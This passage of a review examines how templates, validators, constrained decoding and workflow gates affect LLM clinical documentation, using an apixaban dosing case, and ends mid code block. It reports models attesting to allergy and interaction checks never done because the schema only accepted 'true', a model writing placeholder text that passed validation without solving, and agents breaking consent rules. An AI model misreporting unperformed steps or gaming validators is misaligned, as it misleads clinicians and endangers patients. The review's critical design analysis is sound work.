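Hospitals can also check the model's finished output with a validator, a program that accepts or returns it according to explicit rules. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 320 written clinical scenarios. The validator checked that each required field was present, held the right type of value, used a permitted term or code pattern, and fell within any set range. If it found errors, the software sent a list of them to the same model for correction. After three failed repairs, the case would go to a person.

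Repair raised the share of outputs that complied with the schema from 89.0% to 99.0% (from 854 to 950 of 960). Most repairs worked on the first or second attempt, and a third attempt never helped. Notation caused 96% of the original failures. For example, models wrote "BD" for "twice daily" when the schema permitted only the American "BID", or added a prefix to a procedure code. Repair suits these failures because the content is already right and only the notation has to change.

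Ten outputs never passed validation. In one typical case, the schema was at fault. The model gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a legitimate unit for an infusion, but the schema permitted only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". If the model had changed the unit to mg, the validator could have accepted an order that meant something different.

The outputs that passed have a more serious problem. The schema required two safety flags, for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening, and permitted only the value "true" for each. A model that wrote "false" because it had not done a check would get an error message and a request to correct it. All 950 compliant outputs therefore state that both checks took place, yet the procedure included no separate check of either one. The template itself thus causes steps to be reported but not done. Permitting "not done" would remove the pressure to write "true". Requiring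 the list of drugs compared, with the date and the source, would give a reviewer something to verify.

Some validators discard invalid entries instead of returning them. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, used this approach for a form with 193 possible nursing observations. The model supplied only each field's number and value. Ordinary code then added the field's name and type, and dropped any entry whose number was not on the form. This keeps the form valid, but a real observation entered under a field number that doesn't exist disappears without anyone seeing an error. On a prescribing form, returning the entry would be safer.

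Karim and Uzuner also had the model check its own first draft against the transcript. This raised GPT-5.2's F1 score only from 80.27 to 80.36 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's entries that were correct with the share of the true entries it found. A second check by the same model is therefore a weak substitute for a rule or a second source of evidence.

### Splitting a long form into two stages

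A long form gives a model more chances to break the required format, and most of its fields may not apply to a given patient. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) used a 134-item form for patients with shortness of breath, and the typical clinical note supplied only about 12 answers. In early tests, a small model filling in the whole form at once produced invalid JSON more than 30% of the time.

Zabolotnii therefore split the work into two stages. An LLM first summarises the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Ordinary code then converts the summary into the form, changing "Heart Rate: 105 bpm" to "tachycardic" and entering "unknown" for anything it doesn't find. Small models could reliably produce the nine headings without constrained decoding. The code always used the permitted terms, whereas an LLM given the second stage tended to write, for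 example, "present" where the form required "y".

The form was always valid, but its contents were mediocre. On 200 test notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for the best entry in the competition. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of the errors to facts missing from the summary, which the code cannot recover. That share cannot apply to all types of error, because the main English development run had 170 unsupported entries and only 128 missing ones, so unsupported entries deserve at least as much attention.

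The code rejects certain positive entries unless the summary contains specific evidence for them. For instance, it records active cancer only if the summary contains both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy, because a family history of cancer had been triggering the entry. For the four items with this kind of check, unsupported entries fell from 46 to 14.

Using "unknown" as the default can make an omission less harmful. If the summary leaves out the 82-year-old's weight, the form shows "unknown" and the dose rule allows no dose until a nurse weighs her again, which takes a few minutes. With a default of "normal" or "no concerns", she could get the wrong dose.

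### Whether strict formats impair reasoning

Some researchers worry that a model reasons less well when it must also follow a strict format. The debate began in earnest with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku the same tasks in free text and in structured formats. Scores on arithmetic and word puzzles often fell under the stricter formats. On one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which makes the model return JSON, always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before reasoning. But on a medical task that required choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, perhaps by keeping it to the permitted list.

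Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied that the comparison was unfair because some of the structured prompts told the model to "use the tool" without describing any tool or the fields to fill in. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and structured output came out slightly ahead on each (for example, 78% against 77% on arithmetic). Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops structured generation software, and tested only one model, but the criticism of the prompts is correct. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, another reply, published on dylancastillo.co, agreed that the study had major flaws but concluded that structured output can still hurt performance.

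Newer studies better separate the causes of lost accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text, a prompt that asked for a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. The open-weight models they tested, which anyone can download and run, averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format.

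One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points of accuracy on mathematics when the researchers enforced XML, a format that marks fields with tags. It sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of an answer. These outputs were valid even though the model had skipped the calculation. A dose field that accepts any text could similarly contain "dose according to renal function", which is an argument for limiting the field to a short list of permitted values.

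In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that the loss depends on how hard the task already is for the model. The study used difficult mathematics problems and included a control in which the model covered the same points as the JSON form, but in ordinary prose.

| Model | Free text | Same points in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
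| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku performed equally well in free text, so a hospital could not have predicted from those scores that requiring JSON would sharply lower Haiku's score. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off at the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as long.

Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model on mathematics, even with JSON enforced. The most likely explanation is that their form was shorter. It had one field for reasoning and another for the answer, while Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and required known values, an approach and verified steps. Fan's problems were also harder. A template for a clinical pathway is more like Fan's long form, though comparing three numbers with three thresholds is far easier than competition mathematics.

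Evidence conflicts on whether constrained decoding harms performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models on puzzles and mathematics and found that, with the same prompt, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained output. Restricting the answer to plausible values gave the most consistent gains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three models. Asking for JSON had mixed effects of a few points, while enforcing it lowered performance by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

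Enforcing a format can make a very small model less accurate, even when the model already follows that format without enforcement. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, whether the prompt asked for the format or the decoder enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the new errors were in the meeting's length. For example, one request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180. A validator that checked only the format would have accepted all of these incorrect entries.

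None of these studies tested a clinical pathway, and most used mathematics or logic problems. A hospital that uses one of the leading models probably loses little by enforcing a short template, but one that runs a small model on its own computers, often to protect patients' privacy, could lose a lot. Either can check by running the same cases through its intended model and template, with and without enforcement.

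### Reasoning first and filling the fields afterwards

Where a format impairs reasoning, it usually helps to have the model answer in free text and then convert its answer to the template in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think privately before it wrote the structured answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. In Fan's study, formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

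A second call takes time and costs money. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, when the software starts enforcing the schema. In the paper's later experiments, the switch added fewer than 15 tokens.

For a clinical pathway, this order carries a risk that accuracy on mathematics problems does not reveal. A model that has already written "5 mg twice daily" in its free text may fill the evidence fields to match, so that a template meant to make it consider the weight becomes a place to justify ignoring it. The apixaban template could reduce this risk by dividing the work as follows:

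1. Ordinary software copies the age, weight and creatinine from the record, with dates and sources, and enters "not available" for anything it cannot find.
2. The model reads these fields and the rest of the record and reasons in free text.
3. The model fills the remaining fields, with the dose last.
4. A validator works out *m* and *u* from the copied fields and returns any dose that the rule does not allow.

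With this arrangement, the model cannot alter the evidence to fit its conclusion. The free text should stay in the log. If it contains "5 mg" but the final field reads "none yet: weight needed", a reviewer can see that the validator stopped the model from making the error.

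## Errors that remain in a completed template

A validator can check that a dose follows from the weight, age and creatinine in the template, but not that the weight is still correct or that anyone asked about bleeding. It also cannot check facts that have no field. Errors in any of these are residual errors, meaning errors that remain after a template, a constraint or a review.

### Six ways a valid template can be wrong

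The examples in the table assume a looser apixaban template than the strict one above, with an extra field for active bleeding.

| Residual error | In the apixaban case | How it shows | Design change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Weight 68 kg", and nobody has weighed her | No entry in the record matches it | Software copies the value, and the model cannot type one |
| Default "normal" finding | "Active bleeding: none", and nobody asked | Almost every note has the same answer | The field starts as "not assessed" |
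| True value from the wrong date | 70 kg, from an admission three years ago | The date is old, missing or different from the source | The validator returns values older than a set limit |
| Decisive item with no field | She took warfarin until yesterday and her INR is 2.6, and the template covers neither | Only a comparison with the full record reveals it | Add a field, and search the record for facts missing from the note |
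| Nuance lost to a fixed option | "Active bleeding: no", when she had black stools last week, a possible sign of bleeding | The option is firmer or narrower than the source | Add "uncertain", and show the source wording beside the option |
| Mandatory field that leads to guessing | Staff cannot continue without a number, so somebody types 70 | Round numbers are too common | Permit "not available", with a reason |

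Some of these errors can be detected only by looking across many notes. If staff weigh patients to the nearest kilogram, about one weight in five should end in 0 or 5. If half of a ward's weights do, people are probably rounding or guessing. Similarly, if 98% of notes record no drug allergies but the pharmacy's reliable list shows allergies for 10% of the same patients, at least 8% of the notes must be wrong. The notes alone won't show which ones.

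### Headings that lead to invented content

Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, had LLMs write daily progress notes from transcripts of simulated rounds. Their first prompt already contained a template based on one that clinicians had created. They revised the prompt three times on a single case, mainly to reduce omissions, and added subsections for organ systems and for new and discontinued orders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of expected items missing from the note fell from 31.6% to 18.0%. With another model, the share was higher for the third version (31.7%) than for the first (24.1%), so a template tuned on one model may not suit another.

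The researchers then used the final prompt on five cases, one of which was the case they had tuned it on.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Items omitted | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Items partly wrong or incomplete | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Unsupported items | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Average length | 535 words | 1,094 words |

The newer model omitted far less, but its notes were twice as long and contained more unsupported items. Five cases are too few to establish the difference in unsupported items.

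The organ-system headings appear to have caused some of the unsupported text. Models sometimes wrote plans for blood or hormone problems that nobody on the round had discussed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed one patient's anaemia to critical illness and added that no transfusion was indicated, though neither point was in the transcript. It also wrote that the team would clarify a patient's "code status" (whether staff should attempt resuscitation), which nobody had mentioned. A colleague who reads the note could assume that someone has taken on the task.

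Raters judged nearly all the errors harmless or of low potential harm, and none severe. However, the raters were not blinded, and their initial agreement on what counted as an error was only moderate. Verma and colleagues noticed that the teams in the simulations read out new and discontinued orders at the end of the round, which matched the new subsection. Changing the round to fit the template may be safer than having a model infer missing information.

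Another remedy is to let the model leave out an empty section. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), a vendor's team, included this among several changes to a template for primary care notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The revised prompt also offered "unknown" as the status of a medical problem and listed details to keep, such as quantities and important negative findings. Across 25 consultations, major unsupported statements fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10, where "major" means that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The comparison does not show which change helped, because the earlier template already allowed "not mentioned" and the researchers made several changes at once.

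Leaving out an empty section makes sense for optional topics, such as hormone problems in a patient who has none. But an empty field for a required question, such as one about bleeding, should stay visible and read "not assessed". Otherwise the reader gets no sign that anyone should have asked.

### An example that improved the scores and added critical errors

Designers often put an example answer in the prompt to show the style they want. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this at Essen University Hospital in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*. They had eight open-weight models rewrite technical reports from the hospital's molecular tumour board in plain German for patients. The board is a group of specialists who recommend treatment based on the genetic features of a patient's cancer.

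Both versions of the prompt used the same template, which constrained decoding enforced. The first had only short instructions for each field, and the second added an expert-written example for each field the model had to write. The researchers automatically compared the results with expert-written documents for the same patients. They used ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. With the examples, both scores improved significantly for all eight models. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best model overall, the median ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

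Seven cancer specialists then reviewed that model's documents for 25 patients. Two specialists read each document, and neither knew which prompt had produced it. They called an error critical if it could harm the patient.

| | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Errors marked by the reviewers | 108 | 145 |
| Most common type | Language (37%) | Factual (48%) |

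The increase in critical errors was not statistically significant, and the specialists reviewed only one model, so the true effect could be much smaller than a doubling. The evidence is clearer on how the example caused errors. Reviewers made 18 annotations in six documents of critical errors that the model had carried over from the example. In one case, the board had recommended assessing the patient for a trial aimed at their mutation. The model left out the trial and recommended off-label use of olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared in the example but not in that patient's report.

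The automatic scores probably rose because the examples taught the model to write like the oncologist who had written all the reference documents. Imitating that style brought the text closer to the references even when the drug was wrong. The new errors were also harder to catch, because a proofreader can spot an awkward sentence by reading the document but has to check the board's report to discover that olaparib isn't in it.

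Removing the example would not eliminate the largest group of critical errors (24 annotations in 12 documents), which occurred with both prompts. These errors involved misjudging what was clinically relevant, such as leaving out genetic counselling. Even so, in 52 of the 100 ratings, the effort needed to make a document fit for patients was low or very low.

To limit content carried over from the example, a designer could replace its drug and trial names with placeholders and check that every drug in the output also appears in the source. Pakull and colleagues suggest extracting and verifying the clinical facts first, then writing the explanation from them. The verification would be very important, because when Asgari and colleagues had a model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, major unsupported statements rose from 4 with their earlier template to 25, and major omissions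 rose from 24 to 47.

### Defaults and placeholders

A default answer in a template is dangerous when it looks like a finding. MDedge quotes Wael Salloum, a co-founder of a clinical AI company, on summaries that say "no known drug allergies" for patients who do have allergies. A template with this phrase as its default would produce the same error whenever the model missed an allergy.

Some designers fill missing fields with an obviously false default, which people will notice but software may treat as real. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used 1 January 1901 when the model could not find a date. A program that calculated the time since diagnosis from that date would return more than a century. A separate "unknown" value is safer for both people and software.

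Vague text can work like a default too. In *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 complete the plans in 20 eye-clinic notes and compared them with a doctor's plans. They judged six of the model's plans unsafe. For one patient, the doctor had restarted two kinds of eye drops and asked for a review in four weeks, but the model wrote "Continue. Monitor response." For another, the doctor had booked the removal of a tube under general anaesthetic, but the model wrote that the patient should return in six months.

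A free-text plan field would accept either answer. Separate fields for drug, action and review date would expose the error in the first, because the model would have to enter the drug it was continuing. The second would still get through, since "six months" is an ordinary review date. Satheakeerthy and colleagues also found that the labels "safe" and "unsafe" were too crude. One plan was labelled safe although it proposed to "continue" a laser procedure, which makes no sense.

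Placeholders that state what is missing are much better than false findings, but they can distort the measurement of quality. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared notes written from 250 synthetic consultations. GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% for completeness, against 82.5% for the reference notes, and part of its lead came from stating explicitly what the transcript did not contain. A hospital that counts filled fields should report such placeholders separately. Otherwise, a template could look complete even though nobody had weighed the patient or asked about bleeding.

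### Real values with the wrong date or in the wrong section

Nachbar and colleagues used a small Llama model to fill in a 61-item research form for each of 100 men with prostate cancer, based on their German notes. About 84% of the model's entries matched the existing database. Dates were much less reliable than well-defined items such as tumour stage.

Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. For 24 patients, staff had left the date of a baseline fitness score blank, and the model had supplied one. The researchers found the score in 23 of the notes. The model's date was right for 14 patients and wrong for 10. One of the wrong dates was the 1901 default, and another was for a score that was not in the note. The other eight looked normal but were off by between a week and three months. The software had already taken a majority vote over five answers, and a larger Llama model did no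 better overall.

A validator that checks how old a result is could miss errors like these. If the model copies the patient's creatinine correctly but dates it three months too late, an outdated result looks recent. This is another reason to have software copy a value and its date together from the record. For facts that exist only in free text, a link to the source makes checking quicker. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart-failure patients. A list of disease-specific questions determines what the summaries contain, and key details link to their source documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed records faster, with no loss of accuracy.

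Facts can also end up under the wrong heading. Fatehi and colleagues found that their small model's main weakness was arranging information across sections. Their checker also treated every missing procedure as belonging in the plan, although procedures mentioned in conversation have often already taken place. In a pathway, this mistake lists a completed test as still to do, and the opposite mistake makes a planned bleeding check look finished. Separate "done" and "planned" fields would help, provided that "done" requires a time and the name of whoever did it.

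### Facts and meanings that do not fit a field

Adding a field to a template prevents an omission only if someone anticipated the missing fact. Across all their experiments, Asgari and colleagues found more major omissions than major unsupported statements (286 versus 84 in 450 notes). Their reviewers found the omissions by checking the transcript sentence by sentence, which ward staff do not have time to do.

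*OmitEHR* (2026) automates part of this comparison for summaries of hospital stays. It trains a model to pick out important sentences in the source notes, then uses an LLM to check whether the summary covers them. The training labels come from what clinicians included in their own summaries, which is a sensible guide to importance. But if clinicians rarely mention that they asked about bleeding, the model could learn to rate that question as unimportant. The method should therefore supplement the pathway's list of required steps rather than replace it.

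Searching a record can't uncover a fact that was never entered. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes can document only what people say aloud. If a doctor notices bruises but doesn't mention them, the scribe can't record them.

Loss of nuance is harder to detect because the output contains something on the right subject. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) studied 63 psychiatric notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten for patients. Psychiatrists compared each pair of notes and identified five kinds of error:

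- Clinical misinterpretation: "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient does not express suicidal thoughts. The original also ruled out suicidal intentions and behaviour.
- Attribution: a patient struggled to set boundaries with a parent, and the rewritten note gave this difficulty to the patient's father.
- Distorted content: a family doctor's holiday became something that "may impact" the patient's care.
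- Abbreviations: "n3", a package size for an antidepressant, became "three times a day".
- Sentence structure: a patient had stopped taking paracetamol as self-harm, which was an improvement, but the new wording could suggest that they had stopped a prescribed treatment.

In 20 randomly chosen notes, the psychiatrists counted 134 errors. Speculative additions made up 41% of the errors and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes, even though the prompt had instructed the model to include only information stated explicitly in the original.

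The count is a poor estimate of how current systems perform. GPT-3.5 is an old model, agreement between the raters was low, and the researchers had translated the notes from German, which may have made a code like "n3" harder to recognise. The output was also free text with no template.

The suicidality example also applies to templates, because a field labelled "Suicidal thoughts: yes/no" would narrow the meaning in the same way. A better form would have separate fields for thoughts, intentions and behaviour, each with a "not assessed" option, and would show the psychiatrist's own words beside them. More options make a form longer, so they are worth adding mainly where the distinction changes what staff do next.

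### AI scribes compared with human note-takers

A Veterans Health Administration study, led by Ashok Reddy and published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, compared complete products. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, for a maximum total of 50, without knowing who or what had written each one.

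The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The widest gap was for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The average gap was less than half as large. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by an average of 1.23 points, followed by organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). The average shortfalls on the other seven qualities were no larger than these, so the average total gap could not have been much more than 10 points.

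The study does not isolate the effect of templates because it did not compare the same scribe with and without one. The scribes and clinicians also differed in how they processed sound, what they knew and how they wrote. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were especially wide in visits with background noise or masks, which suggests that some of the problem arose before any template was used. Vendor contracts also ruled out conclusions about particular products.

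A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes from outpatient appointments averaged 37.06 out of 40, and clinicians' notes on the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and organisation (4.67 against 3.89), and slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The results may differ because the clinicians in Reddy's study were writing for a test, while these clinicians were writing ordinary notes. Neither study scored notes after a clinician had corrected the AI's draft.

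### Templates in notes written by people

Notes written by people are a weak standard of comparison in some respects, because they omit a lot. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US veterans' clinics, most of the issues patients raised were absent from the notes. Verma and colleagues cite research in which intensive-care trainees left 22.9% of the relevant data out of their written notes and 42.4% out of their spoken presentations. A template could plausibly reduce omissions of routine data. It is less likely to capture a patient's unexpected concern, because nobody can write a heading for it in advance.

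A more complete note can be less accurate. Nearly half of the veterans' notes contained information or observations absent from the transcript, although some of these could have come from a silent examination or an earlier record. The stock sentence that Berdahl and colleagues found in emergency medicine notes is a clearer example, because it made the notes more complete on paper but less accurate. Entries in fixed fields can also be wrong. When Nachbar and colleagues checked the entries people had made in the research form for ten patients, about 7.5% needed correction.

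None of these studies measured whether a template made patients healthier. The Cochrane review of clinical pathways found fewer complications where hospitals introduced a pathway, but a pathway changes what staff do as well as what they write down, so its benefits can't be credited to a template.

### Comparisons with and without a template

Comparisons of the same model with and without a template are very rare, and the closest studies each change something else. Yang and colleagues ran the same three models with and without schema enforcement, but the schema was in the prompt both times, and no clinician checked whether the notes were correct. Pakull and colleagues kept the template the same and added examples. Verma and colleagues compared successive versions of a template, and the main improvement that Asgari and colleagues report came from replacing one template with another.

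*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that dividing stroke decisions among several LLM agents reduced the average omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5% and the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6%, compared with a single LLM. The study tested a different workflow, so its results are not evidence for structure in general, and a hospital that only added headings to its notes should not expect the same benefit.

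A fair test would give one model the same cases under three conditions: free text with a list of the points to cover, a template in which every field needs an answer, and the same template with "not assessed" allowed. The free-text condition needs the list because a template also tells the model what to include, which a list can do without any fields. Clinicians would then count omissions and unsupported statements separately, since a template that reduces one can increase the other. The test should include cases in which nobody carried out a required step, such as weighing the patient, to show what the model writes when the transcript contains no weight.

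## Constraining the workflow with rules and automatic checks

A template with a "not assessed" option can show that nobody weighed the patient, but it does not stop anyone from prescribing. A workflow constraint can block the next step until there is evidence that the previous one took place. With one in place, the hospital's ordering software would reject the 82-year-old's apixaban prescription until her record contained a weight.

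### What counts as evidence that a step is done

Like the log, this evidence must come from outside the model. *StateGate* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long technical tasks, separates the progress an agent claims from the official record that the software checks. One check counts the files the agent has saved, so the agent can't declare an examination finished too early. Another requires an evidence file for every step before allowing a conclusion. On a ward, a reading sent directly from the scales would serve as the evidence file.

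What the software blocks also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two designs for non-clinical work. In the first, software divided the task into phases and allowed only certain actions in each, but this did not guarantee compliance. In the second, the agent could work in any order, but the software blocked every action that would change a record until the log showed a successful verification. This guaranteed compliance. For apixaban, this result suggests attaching the weight requirement to the prescription itself, not to a "prescribing phase" that the agent might enter too soon.

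A vague condition is weak even when software enforces it. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) models a consultation as nine states, such as collecting symptoms, planning and prescribing. The system can leave the collecting state when its symptom information is 60% complete, and a fallback based on the number of turns can move it on sooner. In a similar system for apixaban, the patient's weight could easily be in the missing 40%, so the condition should explicitly require it. Another rule requires a review or cancellation to follow every prescription "eventually", which would allow the patient to take her first tablets before the review.

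*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate of this kind can refuse an action but cannot force one. If nobody weighs the 82-year-old, the gate prevents a wrong dose but also leaves her unprotected against a stroke. The refusal should therefore create a task for a named nurse, and the software should alert a doctor if the task isn't done by a set deadline.

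### Options in order of strength

Not every method of keeping a model to a pathway withholds anything. The table starts with the weakest.

| Option | In the apixaban case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the guidance | The prompt contains the dosing rule | The model does not apply it |
| Supply the route | The prompt lists the steps in order, from weighing the patient to getting the prescriber's signature | The model skips a step |
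| Edit the text during generation | Software removes "5 mg" if the model writes it before discussing her weight | The model discusses a weight that it invented |
| Block the action | The ordering software rejects a prescription without a recorded weight | The model has the weight and still picks the wrong dose |
| Use a rule executor | Software works out the dose from her age, weight and creatinine | The software receives a wrong weight |

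*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares a written checklist, fresh instructions at every turn and a gate that refuses invalid actions, again on non-clinical tasks. More capable agents did better with the checklist and the instructions, but results with the gate hardly varied between agents, because those results depended on whether the software's record of the task was correct. A hospital that runs a small model would therefore probably gain more from a gate than one that uses a leading model.

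### Supplying the relevant guidance

Google's test of management plans gives the best estimate of what guidance in the prompt can achieve. As reported earlier, the relevant excerpt from *BMJ Best Practice* raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's adherence from 83.1% to 96.2%. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the model the full article on the condition instead, adherence was 92.4%. The difference between the excerpt and the full article was larger for a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 71.6% unaided, 86.1% with the excerpt and 77.5% with the full article.

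A full article covers many kinds of patient, and the model can apply a rule to one kind that was meant for another. The table shows Gemini 3.8 Flash's remaining errors as a share of all its answers.

| Remaining error | With the excerpt | With the full article |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a first-line treatment or main test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Postponed an urgent step or made it conditional | 1.04% | 1.58% |
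| Used the wrong subgroup, cutoff or contraindication | 0.82% | 1.99% |
| Left out a secondary test or supportive measure | 0.96% | 2.55% |
| Total | 3.83% | 7.61% |

Gemini sorted these errors and no clinician checked the groups, so the split is only approximate. One case was a patient with sciatica and a weak foot who needed an MRI scan straight away. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given the excerpt, but usually postponed it when given the full article, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. Reviewers can easily miss a postponed step like this because the plan still mentions the scan.

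An excerpt can also be too narrow. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model had only the section on investigations. It ordered all the right tests but no antibiotics, which were in the treatment section. Similarly, an excerpt with apixaban's dose criteria but not its drug interactions could lead to a prescription that suits the patient's weight but conflicts with her other medicines.

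The researchers chose the guidance in all these comparisons. When Gemini 3.8 Flash instead selected articles by title, its adherence was 91.3% with excerpts and 88.9% with full articles, still well above its unaided score.

### Supplying the route

Agents in BABA-Bench, the patient-advocacy test described earlier, often reached the right outcome but broke a rule on the way. To find out whether planning was the problem, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route at the start of every case. The route listed each operation, the information it depended on and any necessary waits. The route for one woman who needed a new walker had 27 operations, including separate consents for contacting her prescriber, her insurer, the repair company and a delivery charity.

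| | Passed every check, no route | Passed every check, with route | Completed runs that broke a rule, no route | Completed runs that broke a rule, with route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8% | 91.5% | 12 of 54 | 8 of 137 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.0% | 97.2% | 12 of 74 | 1 of 138 |

Both models were much better at carrying out a safe plan than at finding one. They also broke fewer rules when given a plan, which is less surprising because the plan specified when to ask for consent. They could still depart from it, and Gemini broke a rule in eight of its completed runs.

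A real pathway would probably help less, because software worked out each route with a full view of the simulated case, including facts the agent would normally have to discover, such as which supplier the insurer would accept. A hospital's pathway can list "confirm coverage" as a step, but the people writing it can't know the answer for each patient.

In another experiment, the researchers reduced how much the models reasoned. Muse Spark's completion rate fell only from 52.5% to 44.0%, but the share of its runs that passed every check fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. It broke a rule in 38 of the 62 runs it completed. A hospital that reduced reasoning to save money might notice little change in the number of finished tasks, and would have to check the logs to find the extra violations.

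### Editing the reasoning as the model writes it

A stronger option is to correct the model's text before the model reaches a conclusion. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested this on two kinds of sudden hearing loss. Sensorineural loss, which arises in the inner ear or the nerve, needs urgent treatment, usually with steroids. Conductive loss, in which something stops sound from reaching the inner ear, does not need steroids. Two bedside tuning-fork tests help tell them apart.

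The researchers generated 1,000 cases each of sensorineural and conductive hearing loss from templates and gave them to Meditron3-8B, a small medical model. An answer passed if it recommended steroids for sensorineural loss or did not recommend them for conductive loss.

| | Sensorineural cases passed | Conductive cases passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
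| Step-by-step prompt | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Rule-guided edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the pass rate for conductive cases but more than halved it for patients who needed urgent treatment. A developer who tested only conductive cases would have missed the decline. Both prompts averaged less than the 50% that recommending steroids to everyone would have achieved.

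To make the edits, software monitored the text as the model generated it and applied rules the researchers had prepared. It could replace a phrase, go back and try a different continuation, or insert a required statement. In one case, the patient had lost hearing in the left ear and heard the tuning fork louder in the right. The model wrongly classified the loss as conductive, and the software replaced that claim. Other rules stopped the model from naming either diagnosis before it had interpreted the tests. The sensorineural cases needed an average of 17 interventions each, and the answers took 2.8 times as long as with the step-by-step prompt.

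Neither half of the method achieved much alone. On sensorineural cases, checking the text during generation and trying alternatives gave a pass rate of 40.3%, and inserting prepared text without those checks gave 33.7%. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, the full method corrected 610 sensorineural cases and introduced errors in 26. In many of the failures, the model kept returning to its initial diagnosis. In one log, it opened with the same diagnosis three times in a row, and the software rewrote it each time.

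The experiment covers one protocol, one small model and very uniform cases, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on a ward. It also measured only the output, the final treatment, and not the process. This matters because the edits can make a poor process look good. A finished answer may discuss the tuning-fork tests before the diagnosis only because software blocked three earlier attempts to skip them. The log should therefore keep the model's original text along with the edited version.

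### The apixaban dose rule as code

The last two options in the table, blocking an action and calculating the answer, can share the same few lines of code. This Python function carries out the dose rule from the strict template, including its stop when a missing fact could change the dose:

```python
def apixaban_dose(age, weight_kg, creatinine_mg_dl):
    criteria = {
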